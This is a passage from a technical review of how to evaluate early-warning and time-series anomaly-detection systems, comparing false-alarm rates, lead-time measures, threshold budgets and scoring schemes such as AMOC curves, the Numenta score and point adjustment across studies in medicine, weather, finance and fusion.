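The persistence rule has the highest recall even though it is stricter, probably because it allowed a lower threshold within the same limit on false alarms. It also produced more false alarms than the other rules on the new patients, so the table doesn't show that it would catch more events at an equal false-alarm rate.

Zhao calculates hours by counting five minutes for each decision time, but only if at least 27 of the previous 30 minutes have complete data. This leaves out the start of each operation and any period soon after a long gap in the data. The system cannot alert at those times, so dividing by the full length of the operations would have made the false-alarm rate look lower.

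### Counting half-hours on icy roads

Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, predicted ice at 121 roadside weather stations in South Korea. Their model estimates every half-hour whether ice will form within a set period, such as six hours. They count each wrong half-hour separately and do not merge, silence or reset:

false alarms per station-day = 48 × (half-hours with an alert but no icing within the period) / (all half-hours with no icing within the period)

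The daily false alarm count is the false positive rate per time step multiplied by 48, the number of half-hours in a day. At 80% recall for ice within six hours, the count was 3.57. That could mean three or four separate alarms a day, or one that lasts nearly two hours. In either case, the system was in false alert for 7.4% of the ice-free half-hours.

When Yi and Seo added data on the surrounding weather, the figure fell to 1.17 at the same recall. This is a clear improvement, but a count of half-hours can't show whether road crews would get fewer false alarms or only shorter ones.

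Yi and Seo also tested a rule that requires two high scores in a row:

| Rule | Event recall | False half-hours per station-day | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single high score | 80% | 3.57 | 246 minutes |
| Single high score, higher threshold | 70% | 2.14 | 229 minutes |
| Two in a row | 55% | 1.47 | 208 minutes |

The last row has the fewest false half-hours but also the lowest recall. Raising the threshold alone removed 40% of the false half-hours and lowered recall by ten points, and raising it further might have worked as well as the persistence rule. The rule also reduces the number of false half-hours even if recipients still get the same number of alarms, because it makes every false alarm one half-hour shorter. If the score stays high for four half-hours, only the last three count as alerts.

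### Making rates comparable

All three studies report false alarms per unit of time, but they count different things:

| Study | What counts as one false alarm | Time in the denominator | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | an alarm, followed by 8 hours of silence | patient-days with no kidney injury in the next two days | 0.74 per day |
| Zhao | a new activation that matches no episode and does not come during one | five minutes per eligible decision time | 0.16–0.23 per hour |
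| Yi and Seo | each half-hour in alert | half-hours with no icing in the next six hours | 3.57 per day |

Zhao's rates are 3.8 to 5.5 per day. These rates depend partly on how long a system stays silent after each alarm, so we can't conclude from them that the kidney system interrupts people least. If the road-icing system stayed silent for eight hours after each alarm, as in the kidney study, it could raise at most three alarms a day, and its rate would fall below 3.57 with no change to the model.

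To make a false-alarm rate comparable, a report has to include how often the system produces a score and all five settings that turn scores into episodes. It also has to include how it treats late alerts, duplicates and near misses, which periods it leaves out of the monitored time, and whether the rate pools all patients or averages their individual rates. If one patient has two false alarms in one day and another has none in nine days, the pooled rate is 0.2 per day, but the average of the two patients' rates is 1.0 per day. *From Prediction to Practice* uses the average, which gives a patient with a short record as much weight as one with a long record.

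Readers can calculate most of the other rates from raw counts. For System B, this statement would be enough: "The system produced one score a day for 100 days. Alerts used a fixed threshold and a merging gap of two days, with no persistence, silencing or reset rule. There were four alert episodes, of which three matched an event and one did not. The system was in alert on eight days, two of them during the false alarm, and an event was under way on 20 days."

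## Trading events caught and lead time against false alarms

A false-alarm count describes a system at one operating point. Lowering the threshold changes that count, along with event recall and lead time. Suppose that a fourth system, D, gives each day of the 100-day timeline a score between 0 and 1, and that an analyst tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Lead times in days, events 1 to 4 | Events caught | Mean lead of caught events | Effective lead time | False alarms |
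|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 5, missed, missed | 2 of 4 | 5.5 days | 2.75 days | 1 |
| 0.6 | 7, 6, 3, missed | 3 of 4 | 5.3 days | 4.0 days | 2 |
| 0.4 | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 4 of 4 | 5.0 days | 5.0 days | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 keeps all the old alerts, because every day that scores at least 0.8 also scores at least 0.6, and adds new ones. The new alerts may catch more events or give earlier notice of those already caught, but they may also be false. No warning comes later than before, but the mean lead time falls because it now includes events 3 and 4, which are harder to predict and get only three days' notice each. Effective lead time rises because it counted these events as zero when they were missed.

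In real data, lowering the alert threshold can lengthen or shorten the average lead time. Yèche and colleagues tested a standard neural network that predicts rapid deterioration in intensive care up to 24 hours ahead. When they relaxed the required alert precision from 80% to 60%, event recall rose from 52% to 67% and the mean lead time rose from 3.4 hours to 6.2. Part of the increase in lead time may be luck, since a system that alerts more often is more likely to have an alert near the start of each warning window. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, found that lowering the threshold of a simple share-price model raised event recall from 10% to 24% but shortened the median lead time from 6.5 trading days to 5.8.

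A lower threshold usually raises both recall and the number of false alarms, but this may not hold when a system silences alerts after an alarm or merges them into episodes. An extra false alarm can silence the system when it would otherwise have caught an event, and a low enough threshold can merge separate false alarms into one long episode, which reduces their count. Analysts comparing thresholds therefore have to apply the full set of alerting rules at each one.

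### Trade-off curves

The most direct curve plots event recall against false alarms per unit of time, with one point for each threshold. System D's three points are 50% recall at 1 false alarm per 100 days, 75% at 2 and 100% at 6. Recipients who can tolerate two false alarms per 100 days can see that they would get 75% recall. Two curves are comparable only if analysts grouped alerts into episodes the same way, because the false-alarm rate depends on that grouping.

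A second curve plots event recall against alert precision, the share of alerts that come within the prediction horizon before an event. Yèche and colleagues credit it to a 2020 study of circulatory failure in intensive care by Hyland and colleagues. The area under the curve summarises performance at all thresholds in one number. Unlike the first curve, it changes with how common events are. If events became half as frequent and nothing else changed, a precision of 50% would fall to 33%, although recall and false alarms per day would stay the same. Repeated correct alerts for the same event can also raise the curve. Hyland and colleagues limited this effect by silencing the system after each alert.

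Neither curve shows how early the warnings come. Fawcett and Provost included timing in the curve in a 1999 paper on activity monitoring, their name for watching a stream of data for events that call for action. *Activity Monitoring*, a 2001 talk by Provost, describes two functions. The benefit of a correct alarm is s(τ, α, H, D), where τ is the event's onset, α the alarm, H the earlier alarms and D the data. The penalty for a false alarm is f(α, H, D). The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots the benefit, usually a measure of timeliness, against false alarms per unit of time.

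The benefit of an alarm depends on when the event began and on any earlier alarms. In one of Provost's examples, a phone account had five fraudulent calls, three within six minutes early one morning and two about 44 hours later. An alarm the next morning could have prevented the last two calls, but an alarm after the fifth would have prevented none of them. A second alarm that next morning would have prevented no more calls than the first.

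*Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance* (Jiang, Cooper and Neill, 2009) explains how to draw the curve for disease outbreaks. For each threshold, the analyst runs the system on data without outbreaks to find the false-alarm rate. The analyst then adds simulated outbreaks to the same data, finds the first day of each outbreak on which the score crosses the threshold, and averages the delays. The delay for a missed outbreak is its full duration plus an optional penalty. The vertical axis is delay, so a lower curve is better. For an early warning system, the analyst can plot effective lead time instead, and a higher curve is better.

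How an evaluation counts missed events can decide which system looks best. Suppose one system detects nine outbreaks on day 3 and misses a tenth, while another detects all ten on day 8. If the missed outbreak lasted 60 days and its full length counts as the delay, the first system's average delay is (9 × 3 + 60) / 10 = 8.7 days, which is worse than 8. If it lasted 30 days, the average is 5.7 days and the first system looks better. Plotting event recall beside the AMOC curve avoids hiding this choice inside an average.

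The standard AMOC curve also assumes that health officials investigate every alert. Jiang and colleagues generalise it by applying a response rule, such as investigating only after two high days in a row, to the scores before varying the threshold. They tested such rules on records of emergency department visits in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with 240 simulated outbreaks each of influenza and of Cryptosporidium, a parasite. With the two-day rule, SaTScan, a widely used program that looks for local clusters of cases, detected influenza sooner at every false-alarm rate, but detected Cryptosporidium sooner only at low false-alarm rates.

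Waiting a day leads to earlier detection because the persistence rule removes isolated false alarms, which allows a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate. The lower threshold can save more time than the extra day adds. A fair test of such a rule compares whole curves, because a comparison at one fixed threshold would show only the delay.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget

A curve from test data shows what each threshold would have achieved, but nobody running a live system can choose the threshold with hindsight. A realistic evaluation first sets a false-alarm budget, the highest rate that recipients can accept. On validation data, the analyst chooses the threshold, θ, with the best event recall within that budget:

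θ* = the θ with the highest event recall among those where false alarms per unit of time ≤ budget

The analyst then freezes θ* and runs the system on new data. The results should include the realised false-alarm rate, because it will rarely equal the budget.

Singh followed this procedure on daily data for 350 US stocks from 2004 to 2011. An event began when a published statistical test started to flag a stock's price as explosive, meaning its growth was accelerating too much for a random walk. Singh merged flagged periods separated by at most two days and kept only those lasting at least five days. An alert counted as a warning if it came 1 to 10 trading days before the onset. Alerts for one stock within five days of each other formed one cluster, which counted as a false alarm if no event began in the next ten trading days.

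The main model learned from a small sample of the training data in which upcoming onsets were much more common than in the full data. Its results over five successive test periods were:

| Budget, false alerts per stock per year | Realised rate | Event recall | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 trading days |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 trading days |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 trading days |

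The actual rate was 22% above the smallest budget and 18% below the largest. Singh attributes such gaps to differences between the validation and test scores.

One false alert per stock per year adds up to more than one per trading day across all 350 stocks. Events are rare. About 0.71% of the eligible days had an onset in the next ten trading days, which implies roughly 0.0071 / 10 × 252 = 0.18 events per stock per year. At the middle budget, the model therefore caught about 0.04 events per stock per year and raised 1.03 false alerts, or about 24 false alerts for each event caught.

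The median lead time at the smallest budget is also about what chance would produce, since a single alert at a random time in the window would come 5.5 trading days before the onset on average. The higher event recall at larger budgets is the more useful result, although it still needs to be compared with chance.

Comparisons between models need to account for the realised rate of false alerts as well as the budget. At the smallest budget, a version of the model trained on all the training data caught 15.3% of events, against 11.5% for the main model, but it raised 1.16 false alerts per stock per year, more than twice the budget. The main model caught 24.1% of events at a lower realised rate of 1.03. The full-data version did give more notice at that setting, with a median of 7.5 trading days.

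These comparisons rest on only five test periods, and in one of them the full-data model's ranking was worse than chance. Singh also used the cleaned-up list of flagged periods to decide which days were eligible. That list is available only afterwards, so a live system would have scored a slightly different set of days. The results concern the output of a statistical test. Singh ran no trading simulation and does not claim that the alerts would be profitable.

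### Comparing systems at the same recall

Another way to make a comparison fair is to give every system the same event recall and compare false alarms. Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*, did this for a new sepsis model and seven others, using intensive-care records from the MIMIC-IV database. Their false-alarm rate is the share of hours in alert for each patient without sepsis, averaged over those patients. They first chose each model's threshold by its hourly F1 on validation data. The table compares SepsisLens with GRU-D, a neural network designed for irregular measurements:

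| Setting | SepsisLens false-alarm rate | GRU-D false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen by hourly F1 | 4.6% (recall 83%) | 8.2% (recall 92%) |
| Recall of at least 90% | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| Recall of at least 93% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| Recall of at least 95% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

In the first row, SepsisLens has 44% fewer false-alarm hours but misses more than twice as many patients with sepsis. At equal recall, its advantage shrinks to 1% to 6%. The matched figures are averages of three training runs, and Ou and Li report no spread for them, so the remaining gap may be due to chance. Most of the apparent improvement came from running the two models at different points on similar curves.

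Comparing models at a matched recall of 90% shows only which is better at that recall. If their curves cross, a different model can be better at another target. The comparison also uses thresholds from a sweep, so it evaluates the models' scores but doesn't test whether a hospital could set the right threshold in advance.

### Fusion alarms with a 40-millisecond deadline

Setting the threshold in advance can be the hardest part. Koshizuka and Yaguchi tested threshold setting separately from ranking in their study of plasma disruptions in three tokamaks, DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod in the United States and EAST in China. An alarm had to come at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption, a limit based on the time the planned ITER reactor needs to activate its protective system. There was no limit on how early it could come.

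To measure ranking, they calculated AUPRC over whole runs, using each disruptive run's highest score up to the deadline and each normal run's highest score at any time. To measure alarms, they used separate calibration data to choose a threshold expected to give an alarm in about 1% of normal runs, then applied it unchanged to the test data. F1 combined event recall with alarm precision, which counted late and repeated alarms as false.

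The table shows the model with the best average results on each reactor. Temporal label smoothing (TLS) trains a neural network on a target that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the disruption approaches. The random forest is a large set of decision trees.

| | EAST, TLS | DIII-D, TLS | C-Mod, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (AUPRC) | 0.975 | 0.819 | 0.722 |
| Alarm F1 | 0.781 | 0.384 | 0.308 |
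| Event recall | 76% | 41% | 29% |
| Alarm precision | 82% | 37% | 32% |
| Budget, false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation | 126 | 220 | 1,300 |
| Realised rate | 52 | 238 | 4,647 |

The budgets are so different because 1% of runs means many more alarms per day on a reactor with short runs, and a normal run on C-Mod lasts less than a second on average. The random forest had a recall of 29% on C-Mod, but its realised rate was more than three times the budget. TLS had a recall of 23% with a realised rate of 1,549, much closer to the budget. The small difference in F1 between the two models, 0.308 against 0.278, could easily be due to chance.

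Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained each neural network three times, changing only the random seed. On DIII-D, the alarm F1 of TLS was 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613, while its AUPRC stayed between 0.773 and 0.865. Depending on the seed, a developer who trained the model once could have concluded that its alarms were nearly useless or fairly good.

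Ranking is more stable because AUPRC uses the order of all the runs, whereas the alarm threshold depends on a few normal runs with unusually high scores. The DIII-D calibration data had 664 normal runs, so a 1% limit allows false alarms on only about seven. If false alarms are independent, a count of seven has a standard deviation of about 2.6 (√7), or nearly 40%. To measure this effect, Koshizuka and Yaguchi resampled the calibration runs 1,000 times and reset the threshold each time, without retraining. The 95% range for F1, averaged over the three seeds, was 0.288 to 0.526. The choice of threshold therefore explains part of the instability, but probably not all of it.

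Short test records also make the realised false alarm rates uncertain, so a budget expressed per day can look more precise than a handful of alarms justifies. The normal DIII-D test runs total only 1.44 hours, and one model's reported average of 6 false alarms per 24 hours corresponds to a single false alarm in one of its three training runs.

The low F1 scores also need careful reading because they partly reflect how alarms were counted. On DIII-D, the random forest's recall and precision imply that it caught about 62 of 225 disruptions and raised about 96 false alarms. Its false alarm rate on normal runs implies that only about two of these came from such runs, so nearly all the others must have been late or repeated alarms in runs that did end in disruption. The alarm rules did not merge or silence repeated alarms, so a score that wavered around the threshold could raise several. When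 Koshizuka and Yaguchi counted each run only once, the same model's F1 rose from 0.311 to 0.423. In a working reactor, the first alarm would already have triggered the response, so the higher figure may better describe how useful the alarms would be.

A different deadline can change which model is best. The table gives the AUPRC of TLS and of a survival model, which estimates how the risk of disruption is spread over all future times:

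| Deadline before disruption | DIII-D, TLS | DIII-D, survival model | EAST, TLS | EAST, survival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.927 | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.943 |
| 40 ms | 0.819 | 0.725 | 0.975 | 0.922 |
| 100 ms | 0.495 | 0.631 | 0.934 | 0.871 |
| 300 ms | 0.315 | 0.504 | 0.403 | 0.770 |

TLS is better at 40 milliseconds of warning, which may be enough to limit the damage from a disruption. Slower responses that try to avoid the disruption need more time, and at 300 milliseconds the survival model is better on both reactors. The training target for TLS reached back only 120 milliseconds on DIII-D and 240 on EAST, so training did little to reward detecting earlier signs. Koshizuka and Yaguchi recommend extending the target to cover the warning time the response needs.

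### Putting a value on lead time

A budget is easy to explain, but someone still has to choose it. If the costs are known, an analyst can calculate the best threshold directly:

expected cost per year = λ × (C − R × v) + F × c

Here λ is the number of events per year, C the loss from an event without a warning, R the event recall, F the number of false alarms per year and c the cost of each false alarm. The value of lead time is included in v, the average saving per caught event after paying for the response. To find v, the analyst calculates the saving for each caught event from its own lead time and averages the savings. Calculating v from the average lead time would give the wrong answer if, for example, extra notice stops being useful after a certain point.

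Suppose System D protects a crop. An event without a warning costs €10,000. A warning three days ahead saves €4,000, and each further day of notice, up to seven days, saves another €1,000. A false alarm costs €2,000. The four events in the timeline would cost €40,000 without any warnings.

| Threshold | Savings from warnings | Cost of false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | €0 | €0 | €40,000 |
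| 0.8 | €13,000 | €2,000 | €29,000 |
| 0.6 | €19,000 | €4,000 | €25,000 |
| 0.4 | €24,000 | €12,000 | €28,000 |

The middle threshold, 0.6, is the cheapest. Lowering it to 0.4 would save another €5,000 through better warnings, but the four extra false alarms would cost €8,000. Of the three thresholds, 0.6 remains the best as long as a false alarm costs between €1,250 and €6,000, so the grower doesn't need to know the exact cost.

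The value of extra notice can change which threshold is cheapest. If a false alarm cost €5,000, the threshold of 0.6 would still be the cheapest, at €31,000 against €32,000 for 0.8. But if every timely warning saved only €4,000, whatever its lead time, the totals would be €38,000 for 0.6 and €37,000 for 0.8, so the higher threshold would be cheaper.

The same calculation for Singh's stocks shows that a tight limit on false alarms is not always the cautious choice. With 0.18 events per stock per year, the loosest of the three settings is worth using if catching an event is worth at least 1.64 / (0.18 × 0.425) ≈ 21 times the cost of a false alert. For the strictest, the ratio must be at least about 29. Whenever any of the three settings is worth using, the loosest is the best, because recall rose faster than false alerts as the threshold fell. The loosest setting also had the longest median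 lead time, so valuing extra notice more highly would not favour the stricter settings.

The formula treats all false alarms as equally harmful, but the tenth in a week may do more harm than the first, because recipients may start to ignore warnings. An analyst can allow for this by making c increase with F, but would need evidence of how recipients respond.

### Tornado warnings in the United States

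The US National Weather Service reports events caught, lead time and false alarms every year. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) examined the agency's tornado warnings for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The official measures divide each tornado's path into one-minute segments.

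| Measure | Definition | Goal | Record over 12 years from fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | share of a tornado's segments under a warning, averaged over tornadoes | at least 72% | consistently missed |
| Lead time | average notice for a tornado's segments, with zero for those without a warning, averaged over tornadoes | at least 13 minutes | consistently missed |
| False alarm ratio | share of warnings with no tornado | at most 71% | met in 9 years |

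The false-alarm goal is lenient by the standards of most fields because missing a tornado is much worse than taking shelter unnecessarily. Forecasters issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, so the service could meet the goal even if more than 2,000 of them were false. Annual detection figures in NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* include values from 57% to 64%, well short of 72%.

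The service met its false-alarm goal but missed its goals for detection and lead time, as one would expect if it issued too few warnings for its own targets. Issuing more warnings would probably raise detection and lead time but could push the false alarm ratio above 71%. One can't tell from the record alone whether any warning policy could meet all three goals with current forecasting skill. If none could, the service would need better forecasts as well as a different threshold to meet them all.

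The official lead time is also easy to misread. Bewley and colleagues found that public documents define it as the time from the warning to the start of the tornado, although the service has averaged over segments since fiscal year 2008. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas and Fort Worth stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. By the public definition, the lead time was zero. The official figure was 2.65 minutes, because places further along the path had up to nine minutes' notice:

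(1 + 2 + … + 9) / 17 = 45 / 17 = 2.65 minutes

The divisor is 17 because the calculation includes both the first and the last minute. The segment method is reasonable, since people further along the path did receive a warning before the tornado reached them. But it also counts lead time from warnings issued after the onset, which the public definition does not. Bewley and colleagues calculate that the segment method raises the average lead time by 0.85 minutes, or 12%. These figures imply an average of about 7 minutes from warning to touchdown and about 8 by the official method, both well below the goal of 13.

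Both averages count missed tornadoes or segments as zero minutes, so they are forms of effective lead time. If about 60% of segments had a warning, an official average of 8 minutes would mean an average of roughly 13 minutes' notice for those segments. The service could therefore appear to meet its lead-time goal by leaving the misses out of the average.

The national averages also combine weak and strong tornadoes. Of about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, about 1,170 were in the two weakest categories and only 44 were in the three strongest. Much earlier warnings for those 44 would barely change the average, even though they could save many lives. A separate trade-off curve for strong tornadoes would show whether the service could accept more false alarms for them in exchange for earlier warnings.

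## Single scores that include timing

The tornado service met its false-alarm goal but missed the other two, and the goals do not show whether the reverse would have been better. Picking the winner of a competition or training a model requires a single number, so researchers have designed scores that combine correct alerts, their timing and false alarms. Most of these scores come from anomaly detection, the search for stretches of a data stream that depart from normal behaviour. They usually count an alert during such a stretch as a success, but an early warning has to come before the event, so the scores need adapting.

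### Points by the hour in the 2019 sepsis challenge

Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe a competition that did concern early warning. Entrants wrote programs that decided, for every hour of an intensive-care stay, whether to predict sepsis. Each decision earned or lost points according to its distance from the onset. Let h be the number of hours since onset, negative beforehand. With the values in the challenge's public scoring code, a patient who develops sepsis contributes:

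alert: (h + 12) / 6 points from h = −12 to −6, then (3 − h) / 9 points until h = 3

no alert: 0 points until h = −6, then −2(h + 6) / 9 points until h = 3

An alert more than 12 hours ahead costs 0.05 points, as does every hour of alert in a patient who never develops sepsis.

| Hours from onset | −12 | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
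| No alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −1.33 | −2.00 |
| Gain from alerting | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

The reward for an alert peaks six hours before onset, but the difference in score between alerting and not alerting keeps growing until three hours after onset. The score therefore puts the most weight on hours when it is too late for a warning, which makes it partly a measure of recognizing sepsis that has already begun. There is a medical reason for this weighting, since PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* cites estimates that each hour of delayed treatment raises mortality by roughly 4–8%.

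The final score adds up the points for all hours and patients, then rescales them:

utility = (system's points − points for never alerting) / (highest possible points − points for never alerting)

For one patient with sepsis whose record covers the whole period, the highest possible total is 7.5 points and never alerting gives −10.

| Hours with an alert | Points | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after | 7.5 | 1.00 |
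| 6 hours before to 3 hours after | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| Onset to 3 hours after | −2.7 | 0.42 |
| Only the hour 6 hours before | −9.0 | 0.06 |

The third system gives no warning, and the fourth gives six hours' notice. A doctor who acts on the first alert would much prefer the fourth, but it scores far lower because it stops alerting and then loses points every hour.

*Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* lists utilities of 0.40 to 0.43 for the challenge's top five entries. A system that recognised every case exactly at onset, with no false alarms, would score about the same. The utility alone can't distinguish such a system from one that gives early warnings and many false alarms.

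The penalties also determine how many hours of false alerts one patient's correct alerts can offset. Moving one patient from no alerts to perfect alerts gains 17.5 points, which offsets 350 hours of false alerts. Some hospitals would reject that tradeoff, and Reyna and colleagues note that each hospital could choose its own values.

The choice of score affected the ranking. Across entries, the rank correlation between utility and AUROC was 0.79 and 0.84 at the two hospitals that had supplied training data, but 0.05 at a third hospital that had not. One possible reason is that the alert thresholds did not suit the third hospital, which would affect utility but not AUROC.

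### The Numenta benchmark

Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, introduced a score that counts only the first alert for each anomaly. They place a window around each labelled anomaly and reward an alert according to its position y, which is −1 at the start of the window and 0 at the end:

reward = 2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

The reward for the first alert is 0.99 at the start of the window, 0.85 in the middle and 0 at the end. Further alerts inside the window don't change the score. After the window the reward turns negative, so a false alarm just after it is penalized less than one much later.

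In Lavin and Ahmad's worked example, a detector raises a false alarm before the window, then an alert near its start, a false alarm soon after it and another much later. The standard settings multiply false alarms by 0.11:

0.9999 − 0.11 × (1 + 0.8093 + 1) = 0.6909

One early hit therefore offsets about nine false alarms. Missed windows lower the score further. A final step rescales the total so that a detector that never alerts gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

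The windows make this score a poor fit for early warning. Together they cover 10% of the record, regardless of how much notice the recipients need. In the 100-day timeline, the four windows would each last 2.5 days, centred on an onset. System B's warnings, four to six days ahead, would all count as false alarms, while System A's first alert, the day after each onset, would count as a hit. An analyst could substitute proper warning windows, but the reward would still fall only slightly over the first half of each window.

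Lavin and Ahmad also tested a detector that produced random scores. It scored 16.8, while the best detector, from their own company, Numenta, scored 64.7. They had set the weights so that a detector raising alerts at random 10% of the time would score zero on average, but then chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score on the same data. The benchmark is still in use. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) reports the score under its standard settings and under a second set that penalises misses more heavily.

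### Range-based precision and recall

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, let the analyst choose how much timing matters. They treat each labelled stretch as one range and calculate

range recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × cardinality × overlap

Existence is 1 if any alert falls in the range and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the range covered by alerts, and the analyst can give earlier positions more weight. Cardinality is 1 if one run of alerts touches the range and typically 1/x if x runs do, which penalises fragmented alerts. The total is the average over all ranges. Range precision is calculated the same way over runs of alerts, but without the existence term.

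An analyst can apply this to the timeline by treating each five-day warning window as a range and weighting its days 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. B alerts on the second and third days of event 1's window, so its overlap is (4 + 3) / 15 = 0.47. B gets 0.33 for event 2, 0.47 for event 3 and 0 for event 4. C gets 1 for each of its two events. Range precision is 0.75 for B and 1 for C.

| α | Range recall, B | Range recall, C | F1, B | F1, C |
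|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With α = 1, range recall equals event recall. B has the higher F1 only if α is above about 0.65, so the ranking depends on the evaluator's choice of α. Tatbul and colleagues use α = 0 by default, which favours long alerts over catching more events.

Range-based F1 can be set to favor early alerts more strongly than the Numenta score does. Tatbul and colleagues made two sets of predictions, one covering the front of each anomaly and the other the back. The Numenta score was 0.67 for the front set and 0.63 for the back set. Range-based F1, with more weight on the front, was 0.42 for the front set and 0.11 for the back set.

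The two scores also ranked real detectors differently. On records of New York taxi use with three anomalies, the Numenta score was much higher for a detector that missed one anomaly completely, while the range-based score was higher for another detector.

### Tolerance around an event

Salles, Reis and colleagues (2023), in *SOFTED*, address the problem of near misses. Their SoftED scores replace the yes-or-no match between an alert and an event with partial credit that falls steadily with distance:

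credit = max(0, 1 − |alert time − event time| / k)

The tolerance k is the distance at which credit reaches zero. Each alert goes to its nearest event, and each event counts only its best alert. The sum of these credits replaces the number of true positives, so

soft F1 = 2 × total credit / (number of alerts + number of events)

The results for the timeline, with onsets as event times and k = 7 days, are:

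| System | Best alert for each event | Total credit | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 day after onset, four times | 3.43 | 0.34 |
| B | 5, 4 and 5 days before, one missed | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| C | 3 and 3 days before, two missed | 1.14 | 0.16 |

A scores much higher without giving any advance warning, because alerts equally far before and after the onset earn the same credit. Symmetric tolerance makes sense for finding when a change occurred in a past record, which is closer to what Salles and colleagues tested. Their detectors could use each entire series, so even an alert dated before an event could have relied on later data.

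In 4,026 tests, SoftED gave credit for near misses in 36% of cases, and it changed the top-ranked detector for 31% of the series. Tolerance therefore affects the ranking, but these results don't show that the new ranking is better. The default tolerance, k, is 15 observations, which is 15 seconds in data recorded every second and 15 months in monthly data.

### Point adjustment

Point adjustment caused much more trouble than any of these scores. It changes the system's output before scoring. If at least one time step in a labelled anomaly has an alert, the analyst marks every step in that anomaly as correctly detected, then calculates ordinary point-wise precision, recall and F1. The idea behind it is reasonable because, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, one alert anywhere in an anomaly may be enough for a timely reaction.

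In the timeline, this would raise System A's F1 for recognising event days from 0.89 to a perfect 1. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* gives an example in which F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

Long events make it easy to score well by luck. Suppose that a system ignores its data and alerts at each step with probability p. Its chance of hitting an event of L steps at least once is

R = 1 − (1 − p)^L

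which is also its expected recall after adjustment. If a share π of all steps belong to events, its precision after adjustment is approximately

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + p(1 − π))

With random alerts on 1% of steps and events covering 10% of the record:

| Length of each event | Adjusted recall | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
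| 50 steps | 39% | 81% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 300 steps | 95% | 91% | 0.93 | 0.02 |

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that, with point adjustment, random scores could match or beat the leading methods of the time. On data from a water-treatment test plant, random scores had an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. Point adjustment raised scores less on data with short events. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) shows mathematically that point adjustment overestimates performance.

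Event recall also needs only one hit per event, so it would be 95% for random alerts during the 300-step events. Unlike point adjustment, it counts each event once. Suppose a record of 30,000 steps has ten such events. The random system hits about 9.5 of them and raises about 270 false alerts. Point adjustment turns the 9.5 hits into about 2,850 true positives, which gives a precision of 91%. If each event counts once, precision is 9.5 / (9.5 + 270), or 3%. When event recall is used for early warning, every warning window also has the same length, so a long event is no easier to hit than a short one.

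Several modified versions keep the adjustment but apply it under stricter conditions. One gives credit only if an alert comes within the first few steps of the event. With a limit of five steps, the random system's chance of detecting a 300-step event falls from 95% to 5%. Another, called PA%K, requires alerts on at least K% of the event's steps. At K = 20, the random system would need 60 alerts during the 300-step event, but it averages three. However, PA%K also denies the adjustment to a system that raises one well-timed alert.

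*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a different score, the composite F-score, when one alert per event is enough. It combines event recall with ordinary point-wise precision, and the random system would get only 0.18.

*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores, alongside an event-based F1 and versions with a time limit. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) compared random scores with the best of six real detectors on 250 series and found that the other metrics are harder to do well on by luck. The table gives the share of series on which a random score reached at least 90% of the best detector's result.

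| Score | One random attempt | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards closeness to an event | 11% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 7% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 6% |

Affiliation F1 does worst because it tolerates large timing errors. Detections displaced by four times the length of the anomaly still scored close to the best detector. The results for 41 attempts matter because researchers can run a method many times and report only the best run. Range-based F1 and PA%K are more resistant, but on the Numenta data the best of 41 random attempts still succeeded on 35% of series under range-based F1 and 29% under PA%K.

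### Nine properties and 37 metrics

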